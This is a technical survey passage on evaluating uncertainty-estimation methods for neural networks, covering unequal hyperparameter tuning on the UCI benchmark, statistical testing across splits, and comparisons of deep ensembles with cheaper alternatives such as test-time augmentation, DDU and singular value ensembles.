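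Calibration error on new data can be estimated without labels under a suitable assumption. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case where the class frequencies change but the inputs within each class look the same as before. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients have the disease, but an X-ray of pneumonia looks no different. An evaluator can then give the old pneumonia cases more weight so that the old data match the new class frequencies, and compute the calibration error from the weighted data. If the hospital also changes its scanner, the assumption fails and the estimate may be wrong.

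A common approach is to lower confidence for inputs far from the training data. This assumes that distance makes errors more likely. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) shows how this assumption can fail, using a model that divides a single measurement into two classes at a threshold. If the training data lie close to the threshold, the model learns where it is and can easily classify distant values. If the training data include only extreme values, the model doesn't know where the threshold is and makes mistakes on values in the middle. Inputs can be equally far from the training data in both cases, but confidence should fall much only in the second.

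When nobody can justify an assumption about the shift, the remaining option is to label some of the new data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes this for methods that output a set of plausible labels, and finds that setting accurate thresholds for every class takes more labels than finding a rule that is only informative. Detecting severe overconfidence takes fewer labels. With 200 randomly chosen labelled cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal gaps between confidence and accuracy as large as those under simulated cloud.

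## How much of a reported gain comes from unequal tuning?

Even with a proper score and suitable test data, a comparison is unfair if one method trains for longer or gets a wider hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, such as the dropout rate or the number of epochs (passes through the training data). In the clearest case, several newer methods appeared to beat Monte Carlo dropout on a popular set of small regression problems, but much of their lead disappeared once dropout had trained for as long as they had.

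### The UCI regression benchmark

*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) introduced the benchmark, which uses ten tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. The smallest table, on yacht hulls, has 308 rows, and all but one of the tables have 16 inputs or fewer. The network has one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest tables. The evaluator trains it on a random 90% of the rows, tests it on the rest, and usually averages the results over 20 such splits.

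Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) passes means and variances through the network instead of single numbers. The paper that introduced it gave every method 40 passes through the data. This limit made sense because the paper was about speed. On Energy Efficiency, a dataset about heating and cooling buildings, PBP took 19 seconds, while an ordinary network took 675 because it had to search 30 combinations of settings. But the ordinary network had a lower error on four of the ten datasets, including Energy Efficiency, where its root mean squared error was 1.10 and PBP's was 1.80.

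When Gal and Ghahramani tested dropout on the same datasets, they reprinted PBP's results but not the ordinary network's, which had been reported without a likelihood. Dropout's error on Energy was 1.66, which looked good beside PBP's 1.80. The ordinary network's error of 1.10 would have shown that a network of this size could do much better.

### A long run against a short one

Louizos and Welling (2016), in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*, proposed a variational Bayesian network called VMG. They trained it until it converged and compared it with the published dropout figures. VMG had the lower error on eight of the ten datasets, and its error on Energy was 0.54. Two later methods, HS-BNN and PBP-MV, were compared only with VMG, so those comparisons did not test the dropout figures.

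Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, reran dropout on nine of the datasets, leaving out the largest. Gal co-invented Monte Carlo dropout. In one experiment they trained for 4,000 epochs and chose settings by the original procedure. In another they also searched a grid of dropout rates and noise levels, using 20% of the training rows for validation. The table gives the root mean squared error on five datasets.

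| Dataset | Dropout, short run | Dropout, 4,000 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs and grid search | VMG | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| Boston | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.90 | 2.70 | 3.11 |

On Energy, longer training removed about half of VMG's lead and the grid search removed the rest. On Yacht, longer training alone removed the lead. Tuned dropout closed only 39% of the gap on Protein and 26% on Boston. VMG had a lower error than short-run dropout on seven of the nine tables, but it beat tuned dropout on only two and tied it on three.

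PBP-MV still had a better NLL than tuned dropout on five of the nine datasets, and its error was lower on four, higher on four and tied on one. VMG had a lower error than dropout on Boston and Protein, so Mukhoti and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that dropout was second only to PBP-MV wherever it was not the best method.

Equal errors also don't imply equally good uncertainty estimates. On Energy, tuning improved dropout's NLL from 1.99 to 1.21, but VMG and PBP-MV still did better, at 1.06 and 1.01. A simpler model did better than all three, with an NLL of 0.87. It was a tuned ordinary network with 50 hidden units and the same noise variance for every prediction, reported by Ober and Rasmussen (2019) in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*. But on Yacht, Concrete and Boston, that network scored worse than tuned dropout.

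### What the rerun leaves open

Mukhoti and colleagues copied the numbers for the competing methods from the original papers, so dropout was tuned with a grid search and VMG wasn't, and the random splits may have differed. Their results undermine the earlier claims that these methods were better than dropout, but don't establish that dropout is better.

Naval Propulsion shows how a single setting can hold a rival back. VMG's error there rounds to 0.00, yet its NLL of −2.46 is far worse than tuned dropout's −4.45. The probable cause is the prior, the assumption about the noise that the model starts from. Louizos and Welling gave the noise precision (one over the variance) a Gamma(6, 6) prior and left the targets in their original units. With $n$ training rows and almost no error, the estimated noise variance is then about

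$$\frac{6}{6+n/2} = \frac{6}{6+5{,}370} \approx 0.0011,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.033, however well the network fits. A Gaussian of that width has an NLL of about −2.48 when its errors are tiny, almost exactly the published value. Rescaling the targets would probably have improved VMG's score considerably.

Mukhoti and colleagues describe the short setting as 40 epochs, but Gal and Ghahramani used 40 only while searching for settings and trained their final networks for about 400. The number of epochs is also a poor measure of training, because the number of weight updates depends on the batch size (the number of rows used for each update) as well. On Energy's 691 training rows, the ordinary network of 2015 updated its weights after every row and so made about 27,600 updates in 40 epochs. Dropout, with batches of 32, made about 8,800 in 400 epochs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues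 trained their deep ensembles for 40 epochs, which at their default batch size of 100 gives 280 updates per network.

The errors on Energy rise in the same order, from 1.10 to 1.66 to 2.09. The studies also used different optimisation methods, so the number of updates may not be the only reason. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute their ensembles' higher errors to training on NLL instead of squared error, but undertraining could have the same effect. Their ensemble's NLL on Energy was 1.38, which is better than the published dropout result of 1.99 but worse than tuned dropout's 1.21. An ensemble trained for longer might have beaten tuned dropout.

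### Choices that papers often leave out

**Search budget.** A larger search can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose that each method's NLL is normally distributed across settings, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 5 settings will on average be 0.06 below the mean, and the best of 50 will be 0.11 below it. The method with 50 trials will therefore appear better by 0.05 on average.

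Hyperparameter search also introduces randomness. *HyperMC* (2026), which tunes sampling methods for Bayesian neural networks, warns that an unstable search can produce substantially different calibration in otherwise identical runs. Retraining the chosen settings with new random seeds doesn't measure this variation. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tunes 21 regression methods separately for every test condition, in 6,552 searches, which is an unusually careful attempt at equal treatment. But each search uses only the first data sample for its condition, so the results don't show how much a different sample would have changed the settings.

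The validation set for Boston, a fifth of the training rows, has only 91 houses, so the validation score is noisy. This may be why dropout's error on Boston rose from 2.83 to 2.90 after the grid search. Studies also differ in whether they retrain on the validation rows after the search. Retraining on them gives a method 25% more training data.

A study that selects settings by accuracy leaves calibration partly to chance, because accuracy may barely change between settings that give quite different calibration. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* reports this pattern for one setting of its own method. The best point to stop training also depends on which score is used, so the *Torch-Uncertainty* library (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) saves a separate copy of the network at its best epoch for each validation score.

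Validation on familiar data can also select the wrong settings for shifted data. In an experiment on hospital records, *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) found that stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) worsened performance on familiar data, but performance on shifted data first improved and then declined.

Networks often train on randomly cropped or recoloured copies of images, a practice called data augmentation. Lafage and colleagues found that, for labelling every pixel in street scenes, an ensemble of four networks had a better NLL than a single network (0.17 against 0.18) but a worse ECE (1.58% against 0.51%). They attribute the worse ECE to augmentation, but they report no comparison without it. Another possible explanation is that averaging the networks' predictions made the ensemble underconfident.

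### Some methods need tuning more than others

Ober and Rasmussen directly measured the effect of tuning on neural linear models, which treat only the last layer of a network as uncertain and compute its posterior exactly. They tuned most models with 10 random trials followed by 50 rounds of guided search, and compared the results with those from settings a practitioner might reasonably choose without a search.

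Tuning significantly improved the likelihood of all ten models compared, but the prediction error of only seven. The untuned models' largest failures were in their uncertainty estimates. On a dataset of wine ratings, tuning reduced one two-layer model's error from 0.92 to 0.63 and its negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 195 to 0.98. When such a model fits its training data too closely, its estimated noise shrinks towards zero, so it assigns ordinary test errors a likelihood close to zero.

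Without tuning, dropout and variational networks had no failures of this kind on the standard tables. A comparison at default settings therefore favours them, and a comparison after a long search favours the neural linear models. Which comparison is the better test depends on whether the eventual user has the resources for the search.

*Position* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, compares reporting only the best score after exhaustive tuning to p-hacking, or trying analyses until one looks significant. It proposes averaging performance over the whole range of a setting. This would expose fragile methods, but the average depends on the range chosen and includes values that no user would choose.

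Tuning doesn't explain every difference between methods. *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tuned three methods of modelling uncertainty in spatial data. Tuning improved all three, but the choice of method mattered more.

### Seeds, splits and significance

Two runs of the same method give different results because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with 2.3 for nine runs. Repeating an ensemble takes more compute than repeating a single network, because each ensemble needs several trained networks. Lafage and colleagues trained an image classifier three times and combined the three networks into one ensemble, so they could not estimate how much the ensemble's score varies.

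On UCI, most of the variation comes from the splits. The usual standard error divides the standard deviation $s$ by the square root of the number of splits, which assumes that the splits are independent. But any two training sets share about 90% of their rows, and with 20 splits each row appears in two test sets on average. A standard adjustment, the corrected resampled t-test, uses

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}},$$

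where $k$ is the number of splits. For 20 splits of 90% and 10%, this is 1.8 times the usual value. More splits help only a little, because the corrected error never falls below $s/3$.

Some published error bars on UCI were also too large. Gal and Ghahramani reported in October 2016 that the standard errors in an earlier version of their paper were 4.5 times too large. Since 4.5 is close to the square root of 20, the original figures were probably standard deviations. Louizos and Welling had copied the wrong values, as had Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

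With the copied error bars, VMG's lead of 0.34 over short-run dropout on Concrete is 0.6 standard errors. With the correct error bars, it is 2.0 standard errors, which falls to 1.1 after the correction for overlapping splits.

A better test is to run both methods on the same splits and analyse the difference between their results on each one. A split with many unusual houses is hard for both methods, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. This requires results for each split, so it can't be done with copied averages. Ober and Rasmussen used the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. However, they pooled all the splits, which overlap, so their p-values are probably too small.

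A claim that a method is better in general should be tested with the dataset as the unit of analysis. VMG had lower error on eight of ten tables, but if each table were a coin toss, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur 11% of the time. Ranks also leave out the size of failures, so a model can have a good average rank and still fail catastrophically on one table, as Ober and Rasmussen point out.

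Having many results to choose from adds to the risk of reporting a false gain. Nine tables and two scores give 18 comparisons. If two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 60%. Choosing the tables and the main score before seeing the results avoids this.

### Does success on UCI carry over to larger problems?

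Even a perfectly fair comparison on UCI might reveal little about large networks. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) tested this with photographs of the retina in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They trained networks with about 2.5 million weights on 35,126 images to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes, tuning each method separately and training nine models of each. To imitate a clinic that refers the least certain cases to a doctor, they measured accuracy on the remaining cases. They also used a second test set from India, where the equipment and patients were different.

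| Method | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, most certain half | Accuracy, most certain half (India) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 84.2% | 86.1% | 77.5% |
| Variational network | 84.3% | 88.1% | 81.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6% | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 91.3% | 84.1% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3% | 92.4% | 87.1% |

The methods performed almost equally on the full set of images, so the differences after referral mostly reflect how well each method's uncertainty estimates identified doubtful cases. Filos and colleagues contrast these results with a 2016 ranking on UCI, in which deep Gaussian processes came first, variational networks did well and dropout came second to last. They conclude that some methods have in effect been fitted to the UCI benchmark.

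The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it looks. The 2016 ranking comes from the short training runs that Mukhoti and colleagues had criticised, so dropout may have ranked low because it was undertrained. Even with the short-run figures, dropout has a better likelihood than the variational network on seven of the nine datasets in the UCI results that Filos and colleagues reprint. The retina results also leave some doubt, because after referral dropout leads the variational network by about 2.5 standard errors on accuracy but only 0.8 on AUROC for the disease.

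Their more basic objection, which doesn't depend on the ranking, is that UCI favors methods that work with few inputs and tiny networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling from the posterior, did well in the 2016 ranking but could not run on the retina data.

### Shared code and tuned reference results

One remedy is to publish tuned baselines, so that researchers don't have to copy old results or build weak versions of competing methods. In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) released code for 83 combinations of 19 methods and nine tasks, with results over several seeds. They also published the tuning records for the retina task. They ran 50 trials over a wide range of settings and 50 more over a narrower range, chose the settings with the best validation AUROC, and retrained on the combined training and validation data.

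Shared code doesn't guarantee equal tuning. For most of the other tasks, Nado and colleagues refer readers to each method's original paper for tuning details, so tuning budgets may differ between methods. Tuning by AUROC also ignores calibration.

Torch-Uncertainty, a PyTorch library, provides many of the same methods and 26 evaluation scores. Its regression results still use UCI and a network with 50 hidden units, and they are averaged over five runs and reported without error bars. On Boston, its ordinary network has an error of 2.23, well below the best result in the 2018 comparison, 2.70. Better training may explain the difference of 0.47, but so may the choice of test houses. Dropout's error on Boston had a standard deviation of about 0.85 across splits, so a favourable split could easily produce a difference that large. A new method tested on Torch-Uncertainty's splits could therefore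 appear to beat every 2018 result without being any better.

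## Do elaborate methods beat simple neural-network baselines?

A fair comparison requires a strong baseline as well as equal tuning. A method that beats a single network may still lose to that network after temperature scaling, or to the averaged predictions of a few ordinary networks. On ordinary test images, many elaborate methods do no better than a deep ensemble of fewer than ten networks, and several barely improve on a single network. Their advantage is clearer when the task is to detect inputs unlike the training data, or when memory and computing time are too limited for an ensemble.

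### Measuring a method in independent networks

A gain of 0.02 in NLL may be large on one dataset and trivial on another. Ashukha and colleagues therefore ask how many independently trained networks it takes to match a method. They measure performance by the calibrated log-likelihood (CLL), the score at a model's best temperature. Let $\mathrm{CLL}_m(k)$ be the mean score of method $m$ when it averages $k$ predictions, and $\mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l)$ the mean score of a deep ensemble of $l$ networks. The deep ensemble equivalent is

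$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k) = \min\bigl\{\, l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\mathrm{DE}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k) \,\bigr\}.$$

They draw straight lines between the scores for whole numbers of networks, so the equivalent can be a fraction.

A snapshot ensemble comes from one long training run in which the learning rate repeatedly drops almost to zero and jumps back up, and the researcher saves a copy of the weights at each low point. On ImageNet, a snapshot ensemble of 50 copies had a calibrated NLL of 0.830, compared with 0.935 for one ordinary network and 0.823 for five independent ones. On the curve, that score corresponds to a deep ensemble equivalent of 4.2, even though the snapshot ensemble runs 50 networks on every image.

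The study compared nine techniques, using four network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. The reference curves alone required 1,024 networks for the CIFAR datasets and 50 for ImageNet. The table gives the equivalents for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 at 100 predictions per image and for ImageNet at 50 predictions per image.

| Method | Where the predictions come from | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
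|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | One copy of the weights per learning-rate cycle | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | Similar cycles, with random noise added to the training steps | 18.8 | not tested |
| Fast geometric ensemble | Copies saved every few epochs, starting from a trained network | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | Samples from a Gaussian fitted to the weights late in training | 6.0 | not tested |
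| Variational network | Samples from a learned distribution over weights | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with random units switched off | 1.5 | not tested |
| Laplace approximation | Samples from a Gaussian around the trained weights | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Ashukha and colleagues explain the three tiers by how widely each method explores the possible weights. Many weight settings fit the training data well, and they lie in separate regions called modes. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD move from one mode to another. Fast geometric ensembles and SWAG collect many points from a single mode. Variational networks, dropout and the Laplace approximation add noise around one solution. Deep ensembles train each network from a new random initialization, so their members tend to land in different modes and make different mistakes.

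In every experiment, dozens of predictions from any method in the lower two tiers matched an ensemble of fewer than ten independently trained networks. Snapshot ensembles varied much more, with 100 snapshots matching between 6.2 and 100 independent networks on the CIFAR datasets, depending on the architecture. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the deep ensemble's members were undertrained in the case that reached 100. Some of the lower values could reflect tuning, since the team reused the settings from each method's original paper where they could. They think a poor learning-rate schedule may have hurt snapshot ensembles on ImageNet.

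The scale also exaggerates differences between high scores. For the wide network on CIFAR-100, going from one to ten independent networks lowers the calibrated NLL from 0.797 to 0.595, but going from ten to twenty lowers it by only another 0.013. A method equivalent to 20 networks is therefore hardly better in practice than one equivalent to 10.

### Test-time augmentation, an overlooked baseline

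A single network can also produce many predictions from different versions of the same image. In test-time augmentation, the evaluator crops or mirrors the image at random, runs each version through the network and averages the predictions. Winners of image-recognition contests had long used the technique, but Ashukha and colleagues found that researchers studying uncertainty often left it out.

On ImageNet, averaging predictions over 50 augmented versions of each test image lowered a single network's error from 23.9% to 21.1% and its calibrated NLL from 0.938 to 0.805. A deep ensemble of ten networks without augmentation also scored 0.805, so by this measure one network with augmentation was equivalent to about ten independent networks. No method in the ImageNet column of the table was equivalent to that many. With the same augmentation, the variational network scored 0.805 and the Laplace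 approximation 0.809, so modelling a distribution over the weights did not improve the score further.

Augmentation doesn't always help, and like any other method it needs tuning. It helped less on the small CIFAR images, and it raised the calibrated NLL of a five-network ImageNet ensemble from 0.823 to 0.855, because each member saw one random crop instead of the centre of the image. Lafage and colleagues had a worse result with a vision transformer on ImageNet, whose accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.1% and whose Brier score rose from 0.27 to 0.49. A poorly fitted temperature would not have lowered accuracy, so the crops were probably too severe or too few.

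### Plain confidence on tabular data

Simple scores can also compete with an ensemble's more elaborate measures of uncertainty. Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on seven tabular datasets with five practical tasks:

- handing the most uncertain cases to an expert;
- finding the model's errors;
- finding OOD rows;
- detecting that a whole batch of data has shifted;
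- predicting the error rate on shifted data from the share of uncertain cases.

The baseline was plain confidence for the tasks that depend on the model's errors. For OOD rows and shifted batches, it was the average distance from a row to its ten nearest training rows with the same label, which requires no neural network. The table compares both baselines with the uncertainty scores of an ensemble of ten small networks. Results are averaged over the datasets and ten random seeds.

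| Score | Finding errors (AUROC) | Finding OOD rows (AUROC) | Detecting shift (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.798 | – | – |
| Total uncertainty | 0.798 | 0.506 | 0.899 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.796 | 0.470 | 0.893 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.748 | 0.579 | 0.932 |
| Distance to neighbours | – | 0.639 | 0.956 |

The confidence score in the first row, which ties with total uncertainty at 0.798, comes from the ensemble's averaged probabilities. If total uncertainty is the entropy of those same probabilities, as is usual, the tie is inevitable. Every task has two classes, so entropy rises whenever confidence falls, and the two scores rank all cases identically and have the same AUROC. The tie shows that the entropy formula adds nothing with two classes, but it doesn't show that a single network is as good as ten. A single network's confidence scored 0.793, which isn't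 strictly comparable because the single network makes different errors. The comparison with epistemic uncertainty is a real test, and epistemic uncertainty was worse than confidence at finding errors.

On OOD rows, the distance score beat epistemic uncertainty by 0.06, but both were closer to chance than to a useful detector. Part of the reason is that Bouvier and colleagues made the OOD groups by splitting each dataset on one feature and then deleting that feature. In census data on income, for example, men were the familiar group and women the OOD group. Many women's records probably look much like men's without the sex column, and a model that predicts women's income as well as men's should not be less certain about women. The networks also ran with the software's default settings, so a tuned ensemble might do better.

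### A simple density model on well-behaved features

Nearest-neighbour distance works on tables with a few dozen columns, but distances between the pixels of two photographs mean little. For images, researchers instead measure distance between features, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. Two well-known methods that do this, DUQ and SNGP, need only one pass through one network. DUQ compares an input's features with a learned centre for each class. According to *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It also applies spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch or squash its input, so that very different inputs keep different features.

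Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether these methods work because of their special output layers or because of their well-behaved features. Two members of the team had helped to develop DUQ. Their baseline, DDU, keeps the features and simplifies the rest:

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.
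2. Compute the features $z$ of all training images, and fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ to those of each class $c$.
3. For a new image, compute the density

$$q(z) = \sum_{c} \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class $c$. A low density means that the image is unlike the training data, which indicates high epistemic uncertainty. The softmax probabilities still measure how ambiguous a familiar image is.

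DDU beat both DUQ and SNGP at estimating epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that much of DUQ's and SNGP's success came from the features. It also matched deep ensembles on several OOD tests, including CIFAR-10 against house numbers and ImageNet against images from other categories, with a fraction of the compute. However, DDU's density only flags unfamiliar images and doesn't change the class probabilities, so it can't improve accuracy and NLL the way averaging several networks does.

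### The answer depends on the task

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, averaging the results over three runs. The results again differed between judging familiar inputs and flagging foreign ones. The single network was highly competitive at rejecting answers likely to be wrong, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at recognising images from very different sources.

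Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, did worse than the single network at rejecting errors and were among the worst at recognising foreign images. Turkoglu and colleagues also got poor results from an evidential network on a small set of flower photographs. Its ECE was 71.9%, which temperature scaling cut to 4.8%, but its accuracy was still 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for an ordinary network.

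Lafage and colleagues used simulated street scenes to test dropout and four methods designed to imitate an ensemble with less memory or computation. All five had a worse NLL than a single network (0.19 to 0.24, against 0.18), but four of them were better at detecting unfamiliar objects. A full ensemble of four networks was best on both measures. Reporting only OOD detection could therefore make a method look like an improvement even though it worsens the probabilities on familiar images.

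Hofman and colleagues found an even stronger baseline in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. The baseline was an ordinary network with margin sampling, which picks the examples whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. On two tabular datasets, no method beat it, and most did not beat even an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. Ensembles clearly won on CIFAR-10, but an ensemble trained on randomly chosen images matched the single network with margin sampling, so most of the advantage came from better predictions rather than a better choice of examples.

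### Would one larger network do as well?

If most of an ensemble's advantage comes from better predictions, other ways of improving predictions might work as well. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score (summed over classes) of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Compared with a single ResNet-18, they also improved on mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what one would expect between two ensembles of equal quality.

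They also tested the idea that disagreement between members is a special source of information about unfamiliar data. Their measure of uncertainty for a probability vector $f$ is $U(f) = 1 - \sum_k f_k^2$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar{f}$, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar{f}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U(f)]}_{\text{average uncertainty of one member}}.$$

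Suppose five networks each have a confidence of 0.9, and one disagrees with the other four. Each member's uncertainty is 0.18, and the disagreement adds 0.205, for a total of 0.385. The disagreement also equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score is better than the average score of its members, so it measures the benefit of averaging.

As expected, disagreement was higher on shifted images. But among images with the same average uncertainty per member, it was almost the same for familiar and shifted images. The extra disagreement arose because individual networks were less certain about the shifted images. This is a reason to be cautious about treating disagreement as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

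Ensembles also had no special robustness to shift. Abe and colleagues plotted performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary data for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks on error, NLL and Brier score. An ensemble does better under shift than its members, but only by about as much as its performance on ordinary data predicts.

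Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under strong shift. The results are compatible, because Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble on ordinary data, and adding filters doesn't guarantee such a match. Ovadia and colleagues also gave the larger network less computation than the ensembles. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the weights and operations, so a double-width network needs about as much computation as four ordinary ones, whereas their ensembles had ten.

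Abe and colleagues compared models with similar performance but did not match them on computation, so they did not show whether an ensemble or a single network needs less of it. They still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, since training a single network to perform as well can be difficult.

### Ensembles of transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Lafage and colleagues compared a single vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with an ensemble of three on ImageNet.

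| Measure | Single network | Ensemble of three | Ensemble, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| NLL | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| AUROC, very different images | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.2% |

Lafage and colleagues print the ECE values as 0.01 and 0.03 under a heading that gives the unit as per cent. The numbers are almost certainly fractions, meaning 1% and 3%, because with 49,500 test images even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of around 0.5% from noise alone.

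The ensemble improved every measure except calibration. Since averaging never raises mean confidence, an ensemble of calibrated members must be underconfident if it is more accurate than they are:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{ensemble}} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy}_{\text{ensemble}} - \text{confidence}_{\text{ensemble}} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy}_{\text{ensemble}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{members}}.$$

For the vision transformer, the last difference is 1.5 percentage points, about half of the observed 3%. Heavy data augmentation during training may add to the problem if it makes the members less confident to begin with. Temperature scaling corrected the vision transformer's calibration but removed about two thirds of the ensemble's advantage in recognising very different images.

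Packed-Ensembles and MIMO, two methods that approximate an ensemble with less compute, had negative log-likelihoods (lower is better) of 0.78 and 0.72 on the same task, so neither improved on the single network's 0.71.

### Singular value ensembles

Large pre-trained models make the cost of an ensemble harder to bear, since each member is a full copy. Turkoglu and colleagues avoid the copies with a singular value ensemble. They factor each pre-trained weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold fixed directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction. Member $m$ then uses

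$$W^{(m)} = U\,\Sigma^{(m)}V^\top,$$

so it needs only its own strengths, plus small extras such as its own final layer. The members start from slightly different strengths and drift apart during training.

The table compares ensembles of four with two kinds of single network, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with singular value fine-tuning, which also adjusts only the strengths. Each cell gives NLL, then ECE.

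| Dataset | Single, ordinary | Single, singular value | Deep ensemble | Singular value ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.56 / 3.9% | 0.33 / 1.8% | 0.33 / 0.9% | 0.18 / 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 / 6.2% | 0.57 / 1.1% | 0.50 / 3.9% | 0.47 / 2.1% |
| Textures | 1.56 / 11.6% | 0.82 / 8.2% | 1.32 / 7.6% | 0.74 / 6.3% |
| Pets | 0.61 / 8.6% | 0.40 / 1.9% | 0.43 / 13.3% | 0.30 / 2.2% |

The new method had a better NLL than the deep ensemble on all four datasets, but the deep ensemble's members were fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Switching a single network from ordinary to singular value fine-tuning accounts for 44% to 90% of the new method's NLL gain over an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-100 and Pets that single network has a lower ECE than the new ensemble. A deep ensemble whose members all had singular value fine-tuning would be a fairer baseline, as would one with a fitted temperature,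 particularly on Pets, where the deep ensemble's high ECE may be due to underconfidence alone.

The comparison on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions, has similar gaps. With the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2, a singular value ensemble of 16 members had an NLL of 0.43, compared with 0.83 for a deep ensemble of three (a result from another paper) and 1.26 for a single model. The single model was right 84.7% of the time. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.847 and divided the rest equally among three other options, its NLL would have been about 0.60, better than the deep ensemble's. Correcting the single model's overconfidence could therefore remove much of the difference between it and the singular value ensemble, but probably not all. BLoB, a Bayesian method for fine-tuning, reached 0.40 with ten samples, so some elaborate methods may have a real advantage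 here.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

Whether an elaborate method is worthwhile often depends on which resource is scarce. The approaches differ in training, storage and the number of passes through a network for each prediction:

| Approach | Training | Stored weights | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One network | One set | 1 |
| DDU | One network | One set, plus a Gaussian per class | 1 |
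| Dropout or test-time augmentation | One network | One set | Many |
| Snapshot ensemble | One long run | Many sets | Many |
| Singular value ensemble of $M$ | $M$ members together | About one set | $M$ |
| Deep ensemble of $M$ | $M$ networks | $M$ sets | $M$ |

Ashukha and colleagues found that fast geometric ensembles, snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD typically matched the performance of a deep ensemble on the CIFAR datasets with two to five times fewer training epochs. But they needed many more copies of the weights, so prediction took up to 25 times as much computation. This makes them a poor choice for a service that trains once and then answers millions of requests, though they suit a researcher who trains often and predicts rarely.

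A singular value ensemble saves memory instead. With eight members, it adds 1% to the stored weights of BERT, a language model of moderate size, while a deep ensemble adds 700%. With 16 members, it adds about 0.2% to those of LLaMA-2. Both kinds of ensemble need one pass per member to make a prediction, so eight members of either take 175 billion operations for one input. The method therefore helps when the weights of several models won't fit in memory, but not when predictions must be fast.

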